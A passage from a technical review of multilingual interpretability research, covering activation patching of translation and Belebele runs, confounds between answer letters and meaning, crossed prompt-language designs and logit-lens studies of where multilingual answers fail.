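The mean of several states is shorter than a typical state because the parts that differ between items partly cancel out. Multiplying the mean by $\gamma$ restores the typical length, so a weak result can't be due to a short vector.

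The matched and shuffled donors both come from successful runs with the same target language and template. If they work equally well, the effect doesn't depend on the item. Comparing the shuffled donor with the mean shows how much harm the wrong content does, since the mean contains little of any one item's content. The mean difference, which resembles the steering vector of Lim, Aji and Cohn, is the only donor that keeps the receiving run's state. If it has the full effect, a single shift is enough for every item.

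However, the gap between matched and shuffled donors measures everything specific to an item, which in a multiple-choice question includes the correct letter as well as the meaning.

### English first, content one layer later

In six contrasts, the donor run outputs English and the receiving run outputs another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched outputs against the correct English translation using chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the gain over the unpatched output.

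| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

A donor from an unrelated sentence works as well as one from the same sentence. This is possible because the receiving run still has its own source sentence in the earlier tokens, which the model can translate once the patch switches the output to English. Depending on the contrast, 68 to 94% of the outputs were in English, although the receiving prompt, including its worked examples, names another target language six times.

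At layer 17, the matched donor begins to produce a larger gain than the shuffled one (36.1 versus 31.8). The matched donor also does better in the seven contrasts with a shared target language, where the language doesn't change. In these, the matched donor at layer 17 improves the translation by 1.79 points, while the mean lowers it by 0.34 and the shuffled donor by 2.35. The average gap between matched and shuffled donors grows from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. The small gap at layer 16 is also statistically significant (p = 0.04), so content may begin to arrive slightly before layer 17.

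A gain of 1.79 points is small, and most of the gap comes from the drop in score when the state is taken from the wrong sentence. That drop is still evidence that the state carries content, because the shuffled donor provides the right language and task. The conditions rank in the same order on xCOMET-XL.

Qian and Scherrer describe the switch at layers 15 and 16 as an English default. But these donor runs had been asked for English, so the patches alone show that the request has reached the colon by layer 16, not that English is the default. The case for a default rests partly on English function words that the logit lens detects halfway through runs that end in Nynorsk. Those runs translate from English, so the words may have come from the source sentence. The early group also seems to include the one contrast with German donors, which suggests a default towards well-resourced languages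 in Latin script, not only English.

Dumas and colleagues found the same order in Llama 2, where the output language entered the last-token state before the concept did. They mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order may depend on the task.

### The specific target language comes last

When the donor run writes a language other than English, the switch mostly happens at layers 22 to 24 and succeeds less often than with an English donor. When the receiving run was meant to write Khmer, up to 44% of its outputs switched to Chinese and up to 42% to Hindi. Between closely related languages, at most 12% switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The exception is Kashmiri, which the model writes so badly that almost any donor's language can replace it, and all four do so at layer 17.

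There is less evidence for this last stage than for the other two. The layer for each contrast is a median over the outputs that switched, and two of the contrasts had only about 18 (12% of 148 sentences) and 12 (8% of 151). These counts are approximate because the researchers used a language detector for the percentages but counted language-specific letters to find the layer, so the two sets of outputs may differ slightly. The Khmer contrasts had more switches, about 64 and 41.

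### Two more models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 32 layers each.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| Content | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Specific target language | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the switch (chrF++) | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
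| Matched minus shuffled at the content layer (chrF++) | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The stages come in the same order in all three models, but the first two are less distinct in Llama. Its switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor is already slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13. That difference is statistically significant but makes up only 1.6% of the patch's effect, compared with 13% at layer 14. In Qwen, the difference at the switch is larger than in Llama but not significant (p = 0.12), so a small early contribution from content is possible there too.

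The layer for the specific target language comes from only two contrasts, Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Llama, these contain 46 and 45 sentences. If as few sentences switched in Llama as in Gemma, the estimate of layer 24 would depend on a handful of outputs.

### The switch to English is not a few features

Qian and Scherrer also tried to trace the switch to individual features, using sparse autoencoders like those in Karne's Serbian experiment. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features account for about 80% of the average difference between donor and receiving states at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens. Adding or removing hand-checked features left the share of English outputs at 0 to 5%. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to between 76 and 97%.

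For Swedish and Nynorsk, and for Russian and Ukrainian, the pattern is reversed. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features capture 91 to 95% of the difference, but changing them at the last token hardly affects the language of the output. A feature can therefore mark a language clearly without controlling the output language from that position.

Features also provide separate evidence on when content arrives. The researchers removed the features specific to each sentence from the matched donor and kept those shared by nearly all items in the contrast. Compared with using the full donor, this improved the outputs by 4.6 points at layer 16, but made them 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing random features did more damage, so the loss isn't simply the result of removing features.

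These results apply mainly to Gemma, whose autoencoders reproduce the states with an error of 4 to 10% of the states' length. The error is 27 to 55% for Qwen's autoencoders and 45 to 74% for Llama's, so failing to find the right features with them is weak evidence about the models themselves.

### The same patch on Belebele

For Belebele, Qian and Scherrer chose questions that Gemma answers wrongly in one language and correctly in another. The receiving runs are in Norwegian Bokmål, Hindi, Nepali, Ukrainian or Khmer, and the donor runs are in English, Chinese, Hindi, Russian or Swedish. The nine contrasts contain 943 items, more than the test's 900 questions, because some appear in several contrasts. The wording around the question is in English in every run.

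Without a patch, the receiving runs score 0.10 and the donor runs score 0.87, rather than 0 and 1, probably because of the small numerical differences between the selection and patching programs.

With the matched donor, accuracy rises from 0.22 when the patch is at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levels off at 0.26 and 0.24. The share of items on which the patched run gives the donor run's own answer rises from 0.30 to 0.80 between the same two layers.

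As with the Italian failures, guessing alone would raise accuracy to about 0.25, and the shuffled and mean donors do no better. The rise from 0.22 to 0.71 must therefore come from something specific to the item. Qian and Scherrer conclude that content starts to transfer at layer 17, as in translation.

The patch also copies mistakes. At layer 17, the patched runs agree with the donor runs on 80% of the items but are right on only 71%, so on at least 9% both give the same wrong answer. The donor runs are wrong on 13% of the items, so the patched runs repeat roughly two thirds or more of the donor's mistakes. They repeat at most 82% of its correct answers (71 out of 87), which is not much higher. This looks more like the transfer of a finished choice than like help with understanding the passage, though a shared misreading could also lead to the same wrong answer.

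Qian and Scherrer also write that the English default precedes content in this task. The accuracies can't show this, because the model answers with a letter, which has no output language to switch.

### A letter would give the same result

The design of the experiment allows a simpler explanation that Qian and Scherrer do not discuss. The donor's state might contain only the letter that the donor run is about to output.

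- The matched donor supplies the right letter whenever the donor run was right, so accuracy can reach 0.87.
- The shuffled donor supplies the letter of another question. It is right only when the two letters happen to coincide, about one time in four.
- The mean is the same vector for every item. If it always produces the same letter, that letter is also right about one time in four, provided the four letters are correct about equally often.

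At the last layer, the matched donor scores 0.87 and the shuffled one 0.27, and the mean levels off at 0.24. These results are equally consistent with the state carrying only a letter and with it carrying meaning. The same is true of Qwen, where the matched donor scores 0.99 and the shuffled one 0.25, and of Llama, where they score 0.98 and 0.23.

Those last two pairs of figures come from patches at the last layer, where the matched donor has to reproduce the donor run's accuracy, so they don't independently support either explanation. Only the layer where accuracy starts to rise is informative.

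The early rise is some evidence against the state carrying a letter. Layer 17 is halfway through Gemma, and Wong and colleagues could read the letter at the end of the prompt only in the later layers of their two models. But the state could carry the correct option's position, with the model producing the letter in later layers. The options are in the same order in every language, so a position would produce the same accuracies as a letter.

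Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence for such a pointer in English in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate a model's intermediate results. They searched for the part of a state that holds the correct option's position, and copied it from prompts in which the correct option had a different position and letter. If the copied part holds a position, the model should output the letter at that position in the receiving prompt. On ARC-Easy, this prediction was right 88% of the time at the best layer of Gemma 2. In their simpler multiple-choice test, the position was present at the last token in the middle layers.

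Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar order in Olmo. Layer 24 mattered most when the options were reordered between the two runs, and layer 29 mattered most when the options stayed in place but numbers replaced the letters. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the symbol.

*MIB* also tested whether Llama 3.1 represents the carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. Patching between sums that differed only in the carry seemed to locate it at the last token, but in those sums the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer. The method failed completely on randomly chosen sums, where the carry no longer predicted the output, so it had probably found the tens digit instead. Meaning, position and letter are also perfectly correlated in the matched Belebele donors, so patching from them could mislead in the same way.

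### Donors that would separate the explanations

The same-letter control, which uses a donor from another question with the same correct letter, would separate meaning from letter. Other donors can separate the letter from the position.

| Donor | If the state holds a letter | If it holds a position | If it holds meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, same order | Right | Right | Right |
| Other question, other letter | Wrong | Wrong | Near guessing |
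| Other question, same letter | Right | Right | Near guessing |
| Same question, options moved | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Same question, letters reassigned | Wrong | Right | Right |

In the fourth row, the correct text is in a different place in the donor's list and has a different letter. In the last row, the texts stay where they are and only the letters change. Real states may contain a mixture, so the results would probably fall between these extremes and vary from layer to layer.

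Wiegreffe and colleagues used the fourth kind of donor in English, and from a few middle layers onwards the model chose the donor's letter. If the state had carried only the meaning of the answer, the model should have kept the letter that the receiving prompt gives to that answer, so meaning can't be the whole explanation, at least at those layers.

In *Can you map it to English?*, the same-letter control for Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing at layer 14, where the matched donor worked well. A letter or position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the first rise in that model. Nobody has reported the same comparison for Gemma or Qwen, or for donors in Chinese or Russian.

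Qian and Scherrer may not need new runs. In about a quarter of their shuffled pairs, or roughly 236 of 943, the donor's letter should match the receiving item's correct letter by chance, so these pairs can serve as same-letter controls. If the state at layer 17 held only a letter, accuracy would be close to 1 in these pairs and close to 0 in the rest. If it held only meaning, accuracy would be about 0.25 in both groups. Either case would give an overall average close to the reported 0.26, so that average can't distinguish them.

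### Translation avoids the letter but not the first word

The translation experiment doesn't have this problem because the output is a whole sentence, so unrelated items can't share one of four labels and guessing isn't right a quarter of the time. When both runs write in the same language, the matched donor's advantage can't come from a letter or a switch of language. The similar layers in translation and Belebele make it more plausible that content reaches the colon at layer 17 in both tasks, but each task could also involve a different kind of item-specific information that arrives at the same depth.

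The translation results may have a narrower explanation. The last-token state predicts the first token of the output, so the matched donor might carry the first word and little else. A good first word can help the model translate the rest of the sentence, and a word from an unrelated sentence can make the translation much worse. This could account for both the small gain from matched donors and the larger loss from shuffled ones. It is most plausible for patches in the last few layers, where the model has little processing left before it outputs that word. Giving the receiving run the donor's first word as ordinary text, without a patch, would show how much of the effect comes from that word alone.

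A related experiment shows how much the first token can affect a written answer. In *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026) tested three models that answer questions about text in images. The models wrote out their answers, so there were no option letters to copy. For Thai and Hindi questions that a model had answered incorrectly, the researchers replaced the last-token state after the final layer with one from an English run.

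With a donor from the same question, 15 to 43% of the Thai failures at least partly matched the correct English answer. Shuffling the donors reduced this to 4 to 5%, with no exact matches. Most of the output was in Latin letters with either donor, so in written answers too, a transferred state can carry the language without the correct answer. Nonesung and colleagues conclude that the donor can supply the answer, so a successful patch doesn't show that the model already knew it in Thai.

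Their patch comes after the final layer, so it is equivalent to choosing the first token of the answer. The matched donor's advantage there must come entirely from a better first token. Qian and Scherrer also patch at earlier layers, where the state can influence later words directly, but the size of that influence is unknown.

The researchers also tried a mean difference at about three quarters of the models' depth. It recovered 4.5 to 8.3 percentage points more of the failures than a random vector of the same length. The mean difference doesn't contain the answer to any single question, so some of the recovered answers may already have been available in the receiving run. In most of the tests, the gain was much smaller than the gain from matched donors, so copying from a successful run exaggerates how much a change of language alone can recover.

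Even a patch that clearly transfers content doesn't show where the model computed it. Qian and Scherrer note that patching the last token shows what is available there at each layer, but the computation may have happened at other tokens. On Belebele, at least some of it probably did, because Wong and colleagues could identify the winning option at the end of the list, before the model reached the word "Answer". Layer 17 may therefore be where Gemma's choice reaches the colon, after the model has already made it.

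## Changing the language of one part of the prompt at a time

Patching can show when a choice reaches the end of the prompt, but not which part of the prompt made the model choose differently in Hindi than in English. The usual design changes the language of the passage, the question and the options together, so any of them could be responsible. A crossed design changes the language of each part separately. If a model picks the hen when everything is in English and the cow when only the options are in French, switching the options to French changed its answer.

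Two parts and two languages give four conditions, and the languages match in two of them. Comparing two conditions that differ only in the language of one part shows the effect of changing that language.

Changing the language of one part of a prompt can easily change something else by accident. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tested all four combinations of English and Norwegian questions and answers. Only the prompts whose question and answer languages differed contained a request such as "answer in Norwegian", and that request was in the language of the question. The paper warns that its results therefore mix the effects of the question's language, the presence of a request and the request's language. Including a request in all four conditions would have removed the effect of its presence.

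### Moral dilemmas in English and Chinese

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varies the language of a moral dilemma independently of the language in which the model reasons before judging it. The researchers used 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 that they adapted from a Chinese multiple-choice test. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The model had to output "Y" if the narrator acted wrongly and "N" if not, and explain its answer.

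Language models translated each story into the other language. To set the reasoning language, the researchers told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. They tested 13 models, but only nine in all four conditions. Two of the others didn't reason in Chinese when told to, and two produced no separate reasoning.

Write $Y(s, r)$ for the percentage of stories in which a model blames the author, with the story in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of the reasoning language is the average size of two shifts:

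$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{en},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh},\text{en})|\Big)$$

The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, by changing the story language while keeping the reasoning language fixed. Ernie 4.5, for example, blamed the writer of an English Reddit story 54.9% of the time when reasoning in English and 33.7% when reasoning in Chinese. For the Chinese versions of the stories, the figures were 57.4% and 30.9%. Changing the reasoning language therefore shifted the rate of blame by about 24 points on average, while changing the story language shifted it by less than 3 points in either reasoning language.

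Li, Kang and De Bie report that the reasoning language contributes about twice as much variance as the story language. They base this on average shifts, not shares of variance, and their averages differ slightly from those recalculated from the rates the paper prints for each model. The table gives the reported and recalculated averages for the nine models, and the average share of individual verdicts that changed.

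| | Reddit, story language | Reddit, reasoning language | Chinese set, story language | Chinese set, reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported shift (points) | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Shift recalculated from the printed rates (points) | 7.2 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Verdicts that changed (%) | 18.3 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 13.1 |

Some of the printed rates are probably wrong. Grok 4's rate on the Reddit stories moves by about 19 points when the reasoning language changes, but the paper reports that only 12% of its verdicts changed, and a rate can't normally move by more than the share of verdicts that change. The reasoning language has the larger effect on the rate in both versions, so that finding seems reliable, but "twice" is only a rough figure.

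Changing the story's language alters at least as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language, as the last row of the table shows, but it shifts the overall rate less. Translating the story makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, and these changes largely cancel out, whereas reasoning in Chinese mostly makes models more lenient. Transfer failures are individual answers, so for them the story language is at least as important here as the reasoning language.

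The study has no paraphrase baseline, so some of the changes seen with a translated story may come from the rewording rather than the language. The researchers did repeat the Reddit experiment with Google Translate on eight models, and the average shifts were similar to the original ones, at 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story language.

### What the matched conditions missed

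The crossed conditions show how often verdicts change with the story language and how often with the reasoning language, whereas matched conditions alone would give one rate per model and dataset. In four of the nine models, the relative effect of the two languages depended on the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 13.3% of its Reddit verdicts whether the story language or the reasoning language changed. On the Chinese set, it changed 17.1% with the story language and 10.1% with the reasoning language. The relative effect of the two languages also differed between datasets for GPT-OSS-20B, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6.

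The count of four depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Li, Kang and De Bie divide the changes caused by switching the reasoning language by those caused by switching the story language, and call a model story-sensitive if the ratio is below 0.8. GLM-4.6's ratio falls below the cutoff, from 0.84 to 0.73, while DeepSeek-R1's falls further, from 1.13 to 0.86, but stays above it. The two sets also differ in style and topic, so the shift may not be cultural.

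A more serious problem is that some models ignored the instruction about which language to reason in. Ernie never complied when it was given a Chinese story from the Chinese set and told to reason in English. Yet it blamed the author in 43.6% of these stories, compared with 31.5% when it was told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the instruction itself must have changed its verdicts, perhaps because the instruction also assigned the model a nationality of sorts. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language had about 1.5 times the effect of the story language.

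All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers controlled the language in which a model writes out its reasoning, but they recorded no internal states. A model could represent a dilemma the same way in all four conditions and still reach a different verdict after writing a few hundred words of Chinese.

### Before or after the answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on multiple-choice questions in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026). They gave ten open models 960 questions from a professional translation of MMLU and tested every combination of six question languages and six requested answer languages. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones. The requested answer language affected accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

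The order of the output probably explains much of the contrast. In the moral study, the model reasons before it judges, so the language of the reasoning can affect the verdict. Yeom and colleagues asked for the letter first and then a short explanation in the requested language, so the model has already answered before it writes any Hindi. Research on internal states mostly uses prompts where the model gives its letter immediately. The reasoning language doesn't vary in those prompts, so the languages worth varying independently are those of the parts the model reads.

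Yeom and colleagues point out that the 19.8 points are an upper limit on the effect of the question's language. A crossed design separates the parts of a prompt, but the effect of a bad translation of one part is still included in the measured effect of that part's language. Their reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English questions and in up to 10 of 24 Chinese and Hindi ones, mostly in the options.

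### Mixing languages inside the question

The question and the options can also be in different languages. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with MMLU in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Models generally did better when only the question or only the options were translated from English than when both were, probably because the remaining English helped them. Accuracy fell when every part was in a randomly chosen language, from 81.8% to 68.6% for GPT-4.

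Scores were lowest when only the correct option was translated, because the models tended to avoid the one option that wasn't in English. Translating a single wrong option instead raised accuracy above that of the all-English version, because the same tendency now steered the models away from a wrong answer. A crossed design should therefore translate all four options together. Otherwise, the model can choose based on which option looks different rather than what the options mean.

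### An English instruction around a question in another language

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, compared two kinds of prompt and examined the models' internals. In the single-language prompt, the introduction, the instruction and the MMLU question are all in the same language, such as Hindi. In the mixed prompt, the question stays in Hindi but the introduction and instruction are in English. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-32B in percent.

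| Language | Accuracy, single-language | Accuracy, mixed | Responses in the question's language, single-language | Responses in the question's language, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.3 | 76.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| French | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 6.4 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| Hindi | 34.2 | 49.4 | 69.1 | 14.1 |
| Japanese | 43.7 | 60.9 | 52.3 | 25.0 |

In Spanish and French, mixing made no difference. The model already answered almost entirely in English when the prompt contained no English, so an English template can't explain its English answers in those two languages. In the other three languages, the English instruction reduced the share of responses in the question's language and raised accuracy. Accuracy may have risen because the model understood the English instruction better or because it then reasoned in English. These explanations can't be separated when the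 output language changes along with the instruction.

The Arabic score of 6.4% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of those responses probably failed for reasons such as their format. The mixed scores for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are all consistent with a sample of exactly 156 questions, which would make each score uncertain by about eight points. The other model, BLOOM-7.1B, scored close to or below the guessing rate in both conditions, so we can learn little from its accuracy about how it chooses answers.

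For the internal comparison, Tamo and colleagues used the logit lens to decode each layer at every position of the response, then ran a language detector on the resulting words.

| Model | Single-language prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | English dominates, and the question's language rises only after layer 55 | The question's language doesn't recover |
| Qwen-3-8B | English dominates most layers, and only French partly recovers, after layer 25 | English to the end |
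| BLOOM-7.1B | The question's language is strong early, weaker in the middle and strong again after layer 20, with English below 0.1 | The question's language falls below 0.2, with a partial recovery in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish |

The last layers have to produce the words of the response, so the change there is not independent evidence. If the response is in English, the lens must show English at the end. In both Qwen models, English dominates the middle layers with either prompt. This is better explained by the middle layers leaning towards English than by the instruction putting English there, but the lens also tends to show more English than other methods do, as Bayazit and colleagues showed.

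We can't settle this by comparing internal states, because Tamo and colleagues measured their similarity only for single-language prompts. In Qwen-3-32B's middle layers, the average state for a Spanish or French prompt had a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 with the average state for its English version. For Hindi, the similarity was just under 0.9. There is no figure for unrelated questions to compare these with. Repeating the measurement on mixed prompts would need care because it averages over all tokens, so an identical English instruction in every prompt would raise the similarity regardless of how the model processed the question.

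The researchers then retrained only the last few layers on mixed prompts. The share of Qwen-3-32B's responses in the question's language rose from about 8% to almost 100%, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. Similarity in the middle layers barely changed. The language of the response therefore seems to depend on the last few layers, at least in that changing them is enough to correct it.

### English words in every template

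Most parallel questions already mix languages to a lesser degree. Qian and Scherrer, for example, keep "P:", "Q:" and "Answer:" in every language. One template in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) surrounds an Igbo question with English instructions, the headings "Question:" and "Options:", and the letters A to D. An English template keeps the final token the same across languages and avoids new translation errors. A native-speaking linguist later found small problems in the wording of the Igbo study's Igbo instructions.

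The cost is that every prompt contains some English, and this could make a model look more English than it is in at least three ways:

- The last-token state comes right after an English word, so the logit lens may pick up English because the model is continuing English text.
- Identical English tokens make the states for different languages more alike, whatever the question means.
- The English version is the only one that isn't mixed. A Hindi question in an English template may go wrong because of the mixture and not because of the Hindi.

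Qian and Scherrer found the English default by patching with translation prompts, which end with the name of the target language. If those names are in English, as is common, the patched state follows an English word even when the model is about to write Chinese. Writing each language's name in that language would be a simple way to check whether the English word contributes to the default.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that the surrounding text can strongly affect the output. They kept mathematics problems in their original nine languages and replaced only the worked examples and the answer cue. English replacements lowered the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses in the problem's own language by 65 percentage points, and Chinese replacements lowered it by 95. Accuracy rose slightly, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. So this model follows the language of the surrounding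 text, and not only when that language is English. However, the examples and the cue changed together, and several worked examples are a much stronger signal than the single word "Answer".

The effect was avoidable in another model, GLM-Z1. When the examples and cue were in English, its share of responses in the right language fell by 77 points. When the researchers kept these in English but explicitly asked for a response in the problem's language, the share was 97.0%. Accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.8% for the original prompts.

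### Belebele without labels

Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, removed the shared English text from their prompts. Their Belebele prompts separate the passage, question and options with only line breaks, without field names or option letters. Each prompt includes three solved examples in the same language to demonstrate the task, and the model answers by writing out one of the options. The researchers argue that a shared English prompt would build alignment with English into the measurement.

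This removes most of the convenience of multiple choice for studying internal states. Prompts in every language can still end in the same token, a line break, but the correct output now differs between languages, and Al Ali and colleagues had to generate just enough of each answer to identify it. A patch from an English run would also tend to produce an English word, and the same-letter control is no longer possible.

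Alignment with English still predicted accuracy in Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. Each model's best measure of alignment correlated with Belebele accuracy across 44 languages at 0.70 to 0.97. None of these measures used an English prompt, so the template doesn't fully explain the correlation. The correlation may not be specific to English, because languages whose states resemble the English ones mostly have states that resemble those of other languages too. The researchers also picked each model's best measure from 27, which somewhat inflates the correlations.

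A direct test of the template would keep the letters and the French question fixed and compare four templates: English, French, Chinese and line breaks only. If the English in the middle layers comes from the template, it should drop when "Answer:" becomes "Réponse :", and Chinese should appear with the Chinese template. If English is the model's default, it should remain with all four. French normally puts a space before the colon, which can change the colon's token. Leaving out the space is slightly wrong French but keeps the final token the same.

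### A design with eight conditions

A small crossed design for Belebele could vary three parts between English and French: the passage with its question, the four options, and the template. The Latin letters that label the options stay the same. Varying the three parts gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ conditions. With 900 questions, that is 7,200 runs, or 28,800 if the options also rotate through all four positions. The accuracies below are invented.

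| Passage and question | Options | Template | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 81 |
| English | English | French | 79 |
| English | French | English | 72 |
| English | French | French | 72 |
| French | English | English | 74 |
| French | English | French | 74 |
| French | French | English | 73 |
| French | French | French | 75 |

The effect of each part is the average accuracy in the four conditions where it is in English minus the average in the four where it is in French. For the question this is $76 - 74 = 2$ points, for the options $77 - 73 = 4$, and for the template $75 - 75 = 0$. Accuracy also averages 77% when the question and options share a language and 73% when they don't, so mixing them lowers accuracy by 4 points. Matching the template to the question raises accuracy by 1 point, as does matching it to the options.

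In a study that used the English template throughout, the gap between English and French would be 8 points (first row minus seventh). With each language in its own template, the gap is $81 - 75 = 6$. The template has no effect on average, but using the English one throughout adds 2 points to the gap because it matches the English question and not the French one.

Eight conditions are enough to estimate the overall average, the separate effect of each of the three parts, the matching effect for each pair of parts, and one effect for all three together. With 900 questions, an effect of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. The same calculation works on internal states, using the probability that the logit lens gives to English words at each layer in place of accuracy. This would show how much of that probability depends on the template, how much depends on the question, and how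 much remains when everything is in French.

The passage and question change language together here, so separating their effects would require doubling the number of conditions from eight to 16. Adding a version that keeps the answer letters but has only line breaks around the question would bring the eight conditions to 12. Six of the eight prompts also mix languages in ways that few people would write, so an effect that appears only in those six may come from the mixture and have little bearing on how the model handles ordinary French.

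## What answering with a letter leaves out

Varying the template shows how much of the English inside a model comes from the prompt, but a model that answers with a letter never has to write any French. Answering with a letter makes languages easy to compare, but it hides any failure that arises when the model puts its answer into words. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a set of generated reasoning tasks in many languages, reports that some Qwen3 models solved its German tasks but answered "green" where the task required "grün". With lettered options, the same models would probably have been marked correct.

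Some studies deliberately use the fact that a letter needs no translation. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) tests pipelines that translate a question into English, solve it and translate the answer back. It skips the last step for multiple-choice questions.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

A model may pick the right option and still be unable to state the answer, even in English. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, asked 18 open models for the names of mythological figures covering 27 roles in ten cultures, such as the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology. The models were right 67% of the time on average when choosing among ten names, but 26% when they had to write the name themselves. Phi-4 scored 86% and 31%.

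The study by Chelombitko and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models represent the knowledge and lose it on the way to the output. The ten options fill the same role in ten cultures, so a model can choose the only Finnish-looking name without having learned which god it belongs to. The probe they trained on internal states, which identified the culture 79% of the time, also worked on prompts that already contained the name. So the gap may mostly be between recognising a name and recalling it. Either way, a correct letter is weak evidence that the model could have produced the answer. This matters more for MMLU than for a reading test like Belebele.

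Free-form answers don't necessarily expose failures in the target language either. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) uses them to avoid the biases of multiple choice, but converts every answer into English before comparing languages, so "green" and "grün" would count as the same answer.

### Answers that disappear in the last layers

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tried to measure how often a model finds the right concept and then fails to put it into the target language. Two models with 8 billion parameters translated single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. The researchers read the later layers with the logit lens and counted a word as solved if any layer before the last produced the right concept in any language except the source. If $S$ is the share of words solved in this sense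 and $F$ the share that the model finally translates correctly, the share of failures that arise in the last step is roughly

$$\frac{S - F}{1 - F}$$

For example, with $S = 75\%$ and $F = 40\%$, 35 of every 60 failures (58%) would be of this kind. Such failures made up more than half of the total for 78% of the language pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 65% in Aya-23 8B. From Spanish to Marathi, they accounted for 91% of Llama's failures.

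These shares are probably too high, because a translation counts as solved in the middle of the model if a correct word appears in any of several layers and dozens of languages, while the final word has to match a list from Google Translate. Translating a word also requires no reasoning or recall of facts. Only 49% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 31% in Aya were in English, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages.

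Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. They then replaced the last layers with a single linear map, fitted to questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama and from 43.2% to 51.7% in the much smaller BLOOM 560M. This reduced the net number of errors by only about 15% in each model, so either the linear map is a crude substitute or many errors arise earlier. *PolyFact* (2026) reports the same failure and finds that training a model to answer consistently across languages reduces it.

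An answer given as a letter can't fail in this way, so the transfer failures that patching corrected on Belebele must have other causes. A method that repaired all of them could still leave written answers in Marathi as poor as before.

### Two-step questions answered in words

*Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied written answers to questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" The model has to get from Harper to Canada and from Canada to Ottawa. Kim and colleagues built 82,020 such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

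For each language, the researchers kept only items where the model answered both steps correctly as separate questions. They also dropped items that the model could answer with Harper's name or the first relation missing, since it might be guessing from the rest. This selection is useful for studying how models combine facts, but the second separate question has the same answer as the full one, so it also removes most cases in which the model can't produce the answer in Korean. The study therefore provides little evidence about the failures that Bafna and colleagues measured, even though the model answers in words.

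Every prompt began with an instruction to give only the answer, briefly. Without it, the models switched to a multiple-choice format, perhaps because their training data contained so many exams with the words "Question" and "Answer". This would ruin the measurement, which is taken at the final colon of "Answer:". If the model is about to write an option label, its state at that colon prepares it to write the label, not "Ottawa".

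Kim and colleagues first patched the colon between every pair of languages, layer by layer. They did this separately for attention, which moves information between tokens, and for the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token by itself. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the patch ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

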